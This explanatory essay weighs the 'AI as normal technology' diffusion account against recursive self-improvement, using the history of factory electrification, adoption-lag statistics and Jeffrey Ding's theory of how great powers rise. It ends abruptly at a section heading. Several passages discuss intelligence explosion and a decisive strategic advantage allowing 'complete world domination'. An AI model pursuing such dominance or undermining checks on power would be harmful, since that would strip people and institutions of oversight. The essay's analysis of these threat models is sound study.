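# Does slow technology diffusion limit the power that advanced AI gives, or would recursive self-improvement break the pattern?

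## What are the two accounts, and what do "diffusion" and "power" mean in them?

Technology diffusion is the spread of a new technology from the people who first have it to others who could use it. This has usually taken far longer than the invention. Factory owners could buy electric motors decades before most of them had rearranged their buildings and work to get the full benefit. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one that improves many sectors but needs complementary changes in each, such as new skills, layouts and sometimes laws.

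Many researchers put artificial intelligence (AI) in the same class, but they disagree about whether it will spread on the same timetable. If AI changes the world only as fast as people adopt it, a company or government that builds the most capable system gains influence gradually, and everyone else can see it happening. But if AI systems can do the research that makes better AI systems, the builder might gain great power before the technology has spread at all.

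### The two accounts

The best-known version of the diffusion account comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a long causal chain between a rise in what AI can do and any effect on society. Benefits and harms arrive when people deploy a system, and deployment depends on products, habits, organisations and laws, which each change at their own pace. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Many of the limits on what AI can bring about lie outside the AI system, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone involved can see the disadvantages of not modernising it. Better technology has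 long been on sale, but institutional obstacles prevent its adoption and would equally obstruct a more capable computer.

The self-improvement account begins with the companies that build AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that these companies already hand much of their research and development (R&D) to AI systems. Anthropic, a leading developer, reported that the share of its R&D work done by AI on its own, under only broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. A better system can start work on its successor immediately, with no factory to build first. If that loop speeds up progress enough, AI capabilities could advance faster than society can adapt. They could also undermine the checks that states, companies and branches of government exert on one another, because those checks hold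 only while no single actor can far outdo the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor count on slow adoption to give society time to respond, but in that case the delay would not protect anyone, because the leader could act before adoption became widespread.

Chan's group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The group concedes to Narayanan and Kapoor that even AI that surpasses people in general may not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. But it disagrees with them about how much an actor could do in the meantime.

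### From invention to diffusion

People who study technology divide the path from idea to effect into stages, which everyday talk about AI "arriving" treats as one. Each stage is measured differently and slowed by different things. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the diffusion account, illustrates the stages with an AI code editor, a program in which a language model writes software at the user's request.

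| Stage | The code editor | How researchers measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention: a new method | A language model that can write code | Benchmarks (standard tests of models) | Researchers crowding onto the same ideas |
| Innovation: a usable product that puts the method to work | The editor | Uplift studies, which compare work with and without the tool | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
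| Adoption: a person's or firm's decision to use the product | Individuals make simple apps with it | Surveys | The time people need to learn |
| Diffusion into use: people and organisations work differently because of it | Software becomes extremely personalised | Economic indicators | Changes in organisations, laws and norms |

Narayanan treats the last two rows together as diffusion. Keeping them apart is useful because people can adopt a tool long before it changes how they work. Narayanan cites figures from the first years of generative AI, when about 40% of American adults used it but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. A firm that buys the code editor for its whole staff has adopted it, but little has diffused if the same people still write the same programs to the same deadlines.

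A further delay, the adoption lag, is the time between a technology's first use at the frontier and its first use somewhere else, for instance between when the first software company relies on the editor and when the first local tax office does. A benchmark score is evidence about only the top row. Narayanan notes that a model may pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions.

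### Good's argument and its modern terms

Later writers on self-improving AI quote the version of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could in turn design a still better one. Good argued that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

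Good also answered those who saw no point in building an expensive machine with only human intelligence. He thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. He also thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century.

It did not, but the missed date does little to weaken the argument. Two gaps weaken it more. First, Good showed that such a machine *could* design a better one, but not how much better or how soon. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, the sequence may slow down. Second, Good wrote that the explosion would transform society in an unimaginable way, but he did not explain how. His paper does not discuss building factories, changing laws or persuading customers. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection concerns this second gap.

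Present-day researchers split Good's idea into a process and a possible result. The process is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. AI already contributes to its own improvement in smaller ways, so *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, sets the threshold that matters at AI automating all or nearly all of AI R&D. This threshold is lower than Good's, since a system could cross it while remaining poor at diplomacy or plumbing, for example.

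Recursive self-improvement could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI-driven acceleration compresses years of AI progress into months or less. But it can also occur without an explosion. Engineers have long used better computer chips to run better chip-design tools, and no explosion followed, in part because people still did so much of the work. Even heavy automation of AI research is ambiguous evidence of an explosion, as Sarma and colleagues note, because companies may need that much automation just to keep progress at its present rate.

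### Fast progress and fast change

Neither term refers to anything outside AI research. A laboratory could go through an intelligence explosion while shops, hospitals and ministries carried on as before, at least for a time. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish three dates: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when widely used products contain it; and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on work until 2045 may both be right, because they are forecasting different events.

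The word "takeoff", common in this debate, is ambiguous in the same way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff by how long AI takes to get from human level to far beyond it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measures it by economic growth, and calls it slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A leap in capability inside a laboratory that deploys nothing would therefore be a takeoff in Bostrom's sense but not yet in Christiano's.

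Some writers expect both AI progress and its diffusion to be fast. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes both that AI progress has strict speed limits and that advanced AI would diffuse slowly. A reader can accept either claim without the other. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against mixing the two camps' views, because they see each as a coherent picture of how technology affects society and think a blend risks contradicting itself. But their own thesis allows for rapid progress with slow effects, so they cannot consider that combination a contradiction. Sarma and colleagues report that some people consider it especially worrying, because outsiders would see little of what a laboratory had until its owner decided to use it.

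### Two kinds of diffusion, two kinds of power

So far "diffusion" has meant diffusion into use, the spread of a technology through an economy or organisation until it changes how work is done. It can also mean diffusion to rivals, in which competitors acquire a leader's capability through copying, trade, publication or theft. This weakens the leader's position, whereas diffusion into use strengthens it.

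Suppose a software company owns a code editor that does in a day what used to take a team a month. Five engineers use it, but the company's testers and managers work as before, and its customers still need a year to approve any upgrade. The company therefore has few ways to act with the tool and releases little more than it did. Diffusion here means the technology's spread into use, and without it the company is weaker than its technology would suggest.

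Now suppose the company has rebuilt all its work around the editor, its customers have learned to accept weekly releases, and no competitor can obtain anything similar. The company can release a substitute for every product its competitors sell, and none of them can do the same. It has no equal because the editor has not diffused to its rivals. If the editor then leaks and every competitor reorganises in the same way, they all produce far more software than before, but none gains an advantage over the others.

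In this debate, power is an actor's ability to change the world as it intends. Absolute power is that ability measured against a task, and relative power is measured against other actors. The leak in the example leaves every company with more absolute power than it had before the editor existed, but it eliminates the first company's lead in relative power. Which kind matters depends on the actor's goal. A slight advantage over an opponent may decide an auction or a battle, but being better than others at curing a disease doesn't make the disease easier to cure.

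"Diffusion" can mean the spread of a technology to a state's own firms and offices, or its spread to competitors. In Sarma and colleagues' summary, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that past technological revolutions favoured the nations that spread a technology broadly through their own economies, whoever had pioneered it. This first kind of diffusion makes a state stronger. Chan and colleagues mean the second kind when they list diffusion among the things that could preserve checks on power during an intelligence explosion, because it keeps any one state or company from growing too strong. Both claims can be true, but they can seem contradictory when writers don't say which kind of diffusion they mean.

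The two kinds of diffusion often happen together. A company that sells its editor to the public earns money and gets the tool into use, and some of the buyers will be competitors. A developer that releases an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, speeds up both kinds. A company that keeps its best system to itself slows both, but it can still use the system. The diffusion account's conclusions about a whole economy therefore do not automatically apply to a single organisation, which has fewer people to persuade and can order its own staff to change how they work.

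### A question that evidence can answer

Once "diffusion" and "power" are defined separately, researchers can ask which of AI's effects on power must wait for wide adoption, and whether recursive self-improvement can shorten that wait or make it irrelevant.

Some effects of AI require much wider adoption than others. AI will not make a country much richer until many of its firms have changed how they work, but a small team needs only a capable AI system and some computing power to find a flaw in a rival's computer network. Most effects that matter for power fall somewhere between these examples. For each, one can ask whether the actor alone, its suppliers and customers, or society at large would have to adopt the technology first.

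Self-improvement could shorten the wait if more capable systems took over the work of adapting organisations to AI. Sarma and colleagues raise that possibility, and Narayanan and Kapoor's point about outside limits is the main reason to doubt it. Self-improvement would make the wait irrelevant if it let an actor reach its aim without anyone else adopting the technology. If an actor gained a large advantage from a system it had never released, that would be evidence against the diffusion account, at least for that kind of advantage. If a developer's models far surpassed everyone else's but the developer gained little until customers had reorganised around them, that would be evidence for the account. The most extreme advantage is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. To hold one, an actor would have to use its AI very extensively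 while almost nothing leaked to its rivals.

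## How slowly did earlier technologies spread, and why?

People who expect AI to change society gradually base that view largely on history. Economists have measured how long older technologies took to spread, first across American farms and factories and later across most of the world. They also know a good deal about why the spread was slow.

### The S-curve

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches published data on how fast American farmers had switched to hybrid corn. The share of land under the new seed rose slowly, then steeply, then slowly again as it neared a ceiling. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, take this S-shaped curve as the starting point of diffusion research. Its usual formula is the logistic function:

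Y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Y is the share of possible users who have adopted the technology by year t, K is the ceiling, t₀ is the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling, and k is the growth constant, which sets the speed.

If everyone eventually adopts, K is 100%. The ratio of adopters to non-adopters is then 1 to 9 at 10% adoption and 9 to 1 at 90%, so it has to grow 81-fold between those points. That takes ln(81)/k years, or about 4.4/k. A technology that needs 30 years to go from 10% to 90% therefore has a growth constant k of about 0.15 a year. The earlier climb from 1% to 10% takes another 16 years, and adoption never rises by as much as four percentage points a year.

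Early adoption figures are a poor guide to where an S-curve will level off. At 2% adoption, a technology that will stop at 10% looks much like one that will reach everybody. The cause can't be inferred from the shape either, because different processes can produce an S. In some models, firms differ in how much they would gain, and each adopts once the technology becomes worth its price. In others, firms learn from those that have already adopted, so the technology spreads rather like an infection. A price cut would do most to speed up the first process, while better information would do most to speed up the second.

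The curve also counts adopters but doesn't measure how much they use the technology. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito measured intensity of use as well in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, and the logistic pattern disappeared. A factory with one electric motor and a factory rebuilt around electricity both count as adopters, but it took decades for factories to get from the first stage to the second.

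### How factories changed over to electricity

The best-known account of that delay is economist Paul David's 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*. David used electric power as a precedent to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. In 1900, about two decades after Edison's lamp and the first central power stations, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery. They did not supply more than half until the 1920s, which is also when productivity rose in response (Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*).

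Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how steam-powered factories worked. One large engine turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole system turned all day, even when few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop an entire room.

Factory owners first adopted electricity by replacing the engine with a large electric motor. They left the shafts, belts and machines where they were, so people worked the same way as before. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.

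During the 1890s some factories changed to group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft that drove one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors by 1892. Workers could switch off one department without stopping the rest, and factories typically used 20 to 25% less coal. But fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so even a 25% saving on fuel cut total costs by less than 1%.

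The much larger gain came from unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Most engineers of the 1890s advised against it for all but the biggest machines, because it needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. But once the shafts had gone, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy machinery, and factories could spread out on a single floor. In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, summarised reports of output gains of 20 to 30% or more from the same floor space, machines and workforce. These were manufacturers' own estimates, and enthusiasts were probably the most likely to report them, but the gains were far larger than any possible saving on coal.

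Factories began using electric motors in about 1883, but American manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that manufacturing output relative to the capital and labour used had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

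David's main explanation for the delay is that it did not pay to replace old plants that still worked. Suppose an old factory costs $100 a day to run, while a new electric one would cost $110 a day, with $80 going to running it and $30 to paying for its construction. The owner keeps the old factory because it is cheaper. A newcomer, who must pay for a building either way, chooses the electric design. If cheaper electricity and a better layout then cut the new factory's running costs to $65, its full cost falls to $95 and the first owner rebuilds too.

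The real price of electricity fell sharply after about 1914, once regional utilities had largely escaped regulation by town governments and could build large stations and long-distance networks. By then, architects and electrical engineers had worked out the details of electrifying many kinds of factory. Investment conditions in the 1920s also favoured new buildings.

Changes in the labour market also contributed to the surge. David and Wright stress that mass immigration from Europe ended in the same period, and that industrial wages, relative to other prices, rose to between 50 and 70% above their level a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer, which suited factories where one mistake could interrupt a continuous flow of work. The case is strong evidence that the benefits of electricity depended on reorganisation, but weaker evidence for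 any fixed delay, since a different labour market might have made the surge come earlier or later.

### The productivity J-curve

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson generalized this kind of story in a model called the productivity J-curve. The model starts from the fact that when a firm redesigns its processes and trains its staff to suit a new technology, national statistics mostly don't count that work as investment.

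In a hypothetical workshop, 100 people make 100 chairs a day. The manager takes ten off production to plan a new layout and retrain the others. Output drops to 90 chairs while payroll stays the same, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the ten are doing valuable work. When the new layout is ready, the ten return to production and the workshop makes 120 chairs a day. Measured productivity rises by a third from its low point, and statisticians attribute the whole rise to greater efficiency, although part of it is the return on planning that they never recorded. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs in the shape of a J.

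American factories fit the pattern loosely. In the figures Devine reproduces, manufacturing output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half in the next ten years. For a time, owners had been paying for electric motors in addition to the shafts and belts they already had.

The same delay seemed to occur with computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". David (2000) argued in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that the economy was still at an early stage of the change to computers, since they provided only about 14% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1990. Offices had also bought computers without rethinking the work. Producing a letter now involved style sheets, file backups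 and technical support, and David suspected that these extra tasks often took up the time the computer had saved.

American productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, which made David's argument look prescient. But a disappointing technology would also produce a period of poor productivity, and we can't use the J-curve to distinguish delayed gains from disappointing ones until the upturn arrives. David wrote that nothing guarantees the upturn, and warned against using the dynamo's history to forecast the computer's path.

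### The record across countries

Factory electrification is one technology in one country, but broader studies also found long lags. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them, on average, 45 years after their invention. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. Both studies measure from the date of invention, so their lags include any delay in the inventor's own country.

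Comin and Mestieri distinguish two ways a country can be behind in adopting a technology. If its curve of telephone use has the same shape as the American one but starts 30 years later, it has a long adoption lag. If the curve levels off lower, even after allowing for the country's lower income, it uses telephones less intensively. The lags varied enormously between technologies and, for older technologies, between countries too.

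| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag (years) | Lag of a fast adopter (10th percentile) | Lag of a slow adopter (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning spindles | 1779 | 130 | 58 | 171 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 21 | 180 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 4 | 92 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 16 | 71 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 6 | 65 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 | 17 |
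| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Adoption lags shortened everywhere, and they shortened most in the countries that had been slowest. Comin and Mestieri estimate that a technology invented a century later than another reached Western countries in about half the time the earlier one had taken, and other countries in about a third of the time.

Unlike adoption lags, the gap in how intensively countries used technologies was wider for newer inventions. On average, non-Western countries used the technologies at 47% of the Western level. The internet reached the average country within six years, but that country used it less than half as intensively as the West did. Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in lags and intensity together account for about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000. Differences in lags mattered more in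 the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity mattered more in the twentieth.

Fink and colleagues recently extended the data to 31 technologies and found similar averages, with a 41-year lag and 53% intensity. They also found signs that the gap in intensity is closing for technologies invented after 1990. But that finding is based on three generations of mobile networks, measured by how many people live within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone.

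When a technology takes a century to reach other countries, its pioneers have few equals for that century, but when it takes six years, most of the leader's remaining advantage comes from using it more than rivals do. Jeffrey Ding's argument about the rise of great powers is about this advantage from greater use.

### What caused the delays, and which causes AI might remove

An earlier study by Comin and Hobijn found that the speed of adoption depended most on the education and skills of a country's people, its type of government, its openness to trade and whether it had already adopted the technology's predecessors. Together with the factory case, this suggests six causes of delay, which cheap and abundant machine intelligence would not affect equally.

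| Cause of delay | Earlier example | What machine intelligence could plausibly reduce | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Owners kept steam-powered plants that still worked | The price of design and engineering | Materials, energy and interest on loans |
| Complementary investment | Cars needed roads, fuel stations and repair shops | Planning, and any part that is software | Land and construction time |
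| Skills | Few architects knew how to lay out an electric factory | Most of the shortage of expert advice | Manual work that robots cannot yet do |
| Learning | Each industry had to discover which layout suited it | Analysis, simulation and the sharing of lessons | Trials that take a fixed time in the real world |
| Reorganisation | Managers left the shafts in place for decades | Drafting new procedures and retraining staff | The consent of people whose jobs or status would change |
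| Regulation | Town governments controlled electric utilities | Preparing applications and safety evidence | The decision itself, and the politics behind it |

AI differs most from earlier technologies when it comes to skills and learning. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) credit the economist Anton Korinek with observing that AI might speed up its own diffusion by working out how to use it in unfamiliar settings, as skilled workers did with new technologies in the past. A firm that wants to use AI can ask the AI how to go about it, whereas a firm that wanted an electric factory in 1905 had to find one of the few engineers who understood the subject.

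AI also needs less new infrastructure than electricity did. Electric power took more than 30 years to get from American cities to farm households because someone had to build the lines. Appel and colleagues note that AI runs on existing digital systems and that people can use it by typing or speaking. But they find that complex uses depend on giving the model the right information about the business, which some firms may be able to collect only by modernising their data and reorganising.

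Removing some causes of delay may shorten it less than expected. Suppose a technology would take 30 years to spread, with 12 years spent on learning and acquiring skills and 18 on construction, replacing old equipment and getting permission. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the total falls to a little over 19 years, and even instant learning would leave 18.

This arithmetic treats the 18 years as fixed, but some of them may not be. In the factory example, the owner delayed because rebuilding was unprofitable until the new design was good enough. A large enough gain from AI could justify scrapping equipment early or paying builders to work through the night. It could also give a government a reason to change its rules, though it could not make the government agree. So the two accounts of AI differ partly over how many of the remaining delays money can shorten, and how many depend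 on consent or on physical processes that nobody can speed up.

### How far the history applies to AI

An average lag of about 40 years poorly predicts how long any particular technology will take to spread. Fink and colleagues report average lags of two years for 4G mobile networks and 56 years for solar power (solar cells date from 1954). They find that differences between technologies explain about 58% of the variation in lags when considered alone, while differences between countries explain about 28%. A forecaster therefore needs to know which earlier technologies AI resembles. A chatbot on an existing phone is more like 4G, while an automated factory is more like electric power.

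Even the 56-year figure depends on the start date chosen. Fink and colleagues date solar power from the first silicon cell, which Bell Labs made decades before solar electricity was cheap. AI's spread looks slow if you count from the research of the 1950s, but exceptionally fast if you count from the chatbots of 2022. Recent technologies also look fast partly because they are young. Data that end in 2023 cannot show a 30-year lag for a network that opened in 2009.

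The choice of technologies creates a different bias. Comin and Mestieri took their 25 from a database of 104, keeping those that had data from many rich and poor countries and from the early years of their spread. An invention that failed, or that never spread beyond a few rich countries, had little chance of inclusion. Their sample therefore probably makes diffusion look faster and more certain than it is for inventions in general. Readers who already believe that AI will be a major technology can ignore this bias, but those who doubt it have reason to think the averages are too optimistic.

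The most important difference between advanced AI and the 25 earlier technologies is that none of the earlier ones could install itself, which favours the self-improvement account. People had to redraw factory floors around electric motors and reorganise offices around personal computers, and few ever knew how. There is therefore no historical precedent for a technology that supplies the scarce expertise itself. This weakens any confident forecast that AI will take decades to spread, but it is not evidence that AI will spread quickly, because an AI system that can plan a reorganisation still needs someone with authority to approve it.

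The historical averages also describe whole countries, and a single organisation can move much sooner. General Electric, which made motors itself, had electrified a large plant by 1892, when most American factories still ran on steam. It did not have to wait for customers or competitors, but it installed group drive, in which each motor turns a shaft that powers several machines, so the plant still had 5,260 feet of shafting.

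## Why would the spread of a technology, and not its invention, decide which states are powerful?

General Electric electrified a plant long before most American factories did, but one modern company does not make a country powerful. Jeffrey Ding builds on that point in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the state that gains most from a technological revolution is the one that spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy (diffusion into use), even if the main inventions came from elsewhere. He also assumes that diffusion to rivals will happen whatever the leader does, and much of his argument depends on this.

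### From trained engineers to national power

In *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, a podcast from the European think tank ECIPE, Ding asks how, if technology drove Britain's rise, new machines in workshops turned into national leadership. He said that he does not claim to explain everything about that rise, so his question is narrower than his title suggests.

He argues that when a general-purpose technology appears, several countries gain access to it because the field is too broad for any one of them to monopolise. Countries differ in how many people they have who can adapt the technology to a particular mine, farm or bank. Where such people are plentiful, more industries reorganise around the technology, and productivity grows faster across the economy. If a country's growth stays ahead for decades, it becomes the leading economic power and can turn its wealth into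 military and diplomatic influence.

A small productivity gain across many industries can raise a country's output more than a large gain in one. Suppose an industry that produces 3% of a country's output doubles its productivity. If prices and the workforce stay the same, total output rises by 3%. A technology that raises productivity by only 10%, but in industries that produce 80% of output, adds 8%. Small differences in growth also compound. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 2% a year while the other grows by 1%, the faster-growing one is 48% larger after 40 years.

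Ding pays most attention to what he calls skill infrastructure, the education and training that give many people the engineering skills a technology needs. It relieves talent shortages and helps the people who develop a technology share information with the industries that use it, he explained in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*. An engineering discipline turns specialists' know-how into standard procedures that many more people can follow. Ding wrote that "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most", in a passage the host read aloud in *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), an episode of the economics podcast The New Bazaar.

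### The rival theory

Ding's book argues against leading-sector theory, an older explanation which holds that a state rises by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries and earning monopoly profits until others catch up. The Foundation for American Innovation's review of the book, *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner summarising history in those terms. Drezner later reviewed the book in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), a roundtable with Wei and colleagues in the journal *Asia Policy*.

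| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where the gains arise | In one or two new industries, often through exports | In most industries, as each works out its own uses |
| When they arrive | Soon after the breakthrough | After decades, sometimes four |
| Which stage decides the contest | Innovation | Diffusion into use |
| Which institutions matter most | Elite research, and protection against leaks | Broad engineering education, and links between universities and industry |

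The two theories lead to opposite advice about secrecy. If a state becomes powerful by monopolizing innovation, its government should keep inventions from rivals, but if rivals will get them anyway, the government does better to help its own firms use them. Ding's advice therefore depends on his assumption that no country can keep the frontier to itself. Training the most electricians would hardly have mattered if one country had been able to keep electricity from all the others.

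### Three industrial revolutions

Ding tested the theories on three periods in which one power overtook another or seemed about to. In *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, the Oxford thesis behind the book, Ding (2021) also considered two other explanations: that foreign threats push states to modernise, and that different types of capitalism suit different technologies. Ding concluded that the evidence favoured diffusion over leading sectors.

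Ding attributes Britain's rise, from about 1780 to 1840, to the spread of iron machinery through many trades. Britain managed this because unusually many of its people understood applied mechanics, which some learned from evening lectures at mechanics' institutes. Leading-sector theorists instead credit cotton, because Britain mechanised spinning and dominated the new industry. On their account, growth should have come early and mostly from textiles, but Ding found that productivity and industrial output did not start to climb steeply until decades after the spinning jenny and the water frame. France was also producing many of the major breakthroughs, so inventiveness alone does not explain why Britain moved ahead of it.

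Cheap coal is the obvious alternative explanation for Britain's rise. Ding answered in the ECIPE interview that the Netherlands, which Britain overtook, also had cheap coal by the time iron machinery took off. He thinks this point applies less strongly to France.

During the second industrial revolution, from 1870 to 1913, Germany had the most admired leading sector. It dominated the production of synthetic dyes, and the best American chemistry students went to German universities for their doctorates. According to leading-sector theory, Germany should have become the strongest economic power. But according to Ding, the United States overtook Britain in productivity and Germany never did. American manufacturers had spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, helped by a large supply of mechanical engineers. Even in chemistry, the Americans gained from breadth, because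 universities such as MIT taught chemical engineering as a set of general processes that graduates could apply to oil or preserved food as well as to dyes.

This result depends on how power is measured. In the thesis, Ding described the same period as one in which America and Germany both overtook Britain. Judged by its army, Germany in 1914 would probably count as a success. Electricity also explains less of the American case than one might expect, because the surge in factory productivity came in the 1920s, after the period ended.

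The third case is Japan, whose firms led in consumer electronics and semiconductors in the 1980s. Many commentators expected the country to overtake the United States. In the early 1990s, its total output reached 71% of the American figure and its output per person about 85%, but then its growth stalled. Ding told China Leadership Monitor that Japanese productivity kept growing as fast as American productivity in the industries that made information technology, but fell far behind in the industries that used it intensively.

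Ding traces part of the difference to how the two countries trained and recruited software engineers. Japan's education ministry tried to control the software curriculum, and strict immigration rules kept out foreign programmers. American universities set their own courses, and American companies hired from all over the world.

Japan is the most informative case because it had the leading sectors and still did not overtake the United States, so leading sectors are not enough on their own. It is harder to show that weak diffusion stopped Japan, since its share and property prices collapsed at about the same time.

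The book also includes a statistical test covering many more countries. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen describe it as an analysis of software-engineering skill infrastructure and computerisation. It tests whether a broad base of skills helps a technology spread, which is the first half of Ding's argument. It can't establish the second half, that this spread decides which states become powerful, because few of the countries in any such sample could become great powers however well they used computers. Ding also told The New Bazaar about other research in which signs of diffusion, such as the number of books published about a technology, predicted long-run productivity better than patents and research spending did.

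### The United States, China and the AI marathon

Ding thinks AI is more likely than any other current technology to be a general-purpose one. Machine-learning patents get citations from a much wider range of technical fields than biotechnology patents do. Advances in AI also change how companies make electric cars, while better electric cars do little for AI. Ding therefore expects China's success with electric cars to matter less to the balance of power than many people think.

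Ding thinks the United States is well placed to lead in using AI. His best-known evidence is a count of universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference in 2020 or 2021. The United States had 159 and China had 29. Ding set the bar low to see how many places could train an average AI engineer. China also produced less than half as many papers written jointly by university and industry researchers as the United States did. In May 2026, in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, he added that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. He calls this pattern of strong innovation and weak adoption China's "diffusion deficit".

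The university count is weaker evidence than the gap suggests, because a college can train thousands of competent engineers without publishing at a top conference, and the figures are more than five years old. Other indicators depend on what they are adjusted for. On a podcast from ITIF, an American technology think tank, a host pointed out that China had installed more industrial robots in 2022 than the rest of the world combined. Ding replied that the figure looks much less impressive per worker. ITIF's president, Rob Atkinson, answered that a robot saves less money where wages are low, and that the number is high for a country with Chinese wages.

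When The New Bazaar's host raised the question of which skills AI requires, Ding agreed that creativity, the humanities or clear communication might matter as well as engineering. If firms can learn from AI how to use it, a country with few engineers is at less of a disadvantage than it would have been in the age of machine tools.

China's government has adopted a strategy that resembles Ding's advice. *China's Diffusion-Forward AI Strategy*, a working paper by Meg Rithmire and Hao Chen, covers how China treats AI as an input to factories, robotics and logistics, according to Harvard Business School's AI Institute. The security website War on the Rocks says there is little public evidence that the Chinese state sees a breakthrough to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, as a serious threat in the medium term. It cites a commentator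 who says that Chinese policymakers care far more about near-term adoption. According to an interview from the Harvard Kennedy School, a country can lead in language models without leading in the use of AI in the physical world.

Ding doubts that the strategy will work. He accepts that a government can build a high-speed rail network by decree, but he argues that small and medium-sized firms adopt a general-purpose technology only when market forces lead them to. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, but the United States built the larger economy around satellites. Ding also distrusts announcements of adoption. He thinks the Chinese hospitals that said they had integrated the DeepSeek model mostly wanted publicity. Ding and those who take China's strategy more seriously disagree about whether orders from Beijing change how firms work. If the orders do, his own theory implies that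 China could win.

RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) applies the same reasoning to American policy. It proposes that the United States prepare for an "AI diffusion marathon", with a national strategy for getting AI into use. According to the paper, American security officials and analysts imagine a sprint that the first country to produce AGI will win within a few years. A 2025 commentary from CNAS, another research organisation, also argues that the United States will not win merely because its models beat Chinese ones on benchmarks.

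Ding would put more money into community colleges and into programmes that help small manufacturers adopt new methods. He explains that governments neglect these because chip companies lobby for chip factories, while no organised group lobbies for slightly better engineering courses everywhere. After Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022, money for factories moved much faster than money for training.

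How soon AI affects the balance of power also matters for whether export controls on AI chips make sense. Controls may slow China at first but encourage it to build a chip industry that later controls cannot restrict. If AI determines the balance of power within two years, that industry would develop too late to matter. Ding thinks it could matter a great deal if AI's effects take a decade or more.

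Jackson (2026), also from RAND, describes the contest in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* as both a sprint to build the best systems and a marathon to accumulate net benefits, meaning the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. The marathon comparison would mislead if an early lead helped the leader advance faster and kept others from catching up, as in the self-reinforcing lead that other RAND researchers call a decisive economic advantage.

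### Objections from the reviewers

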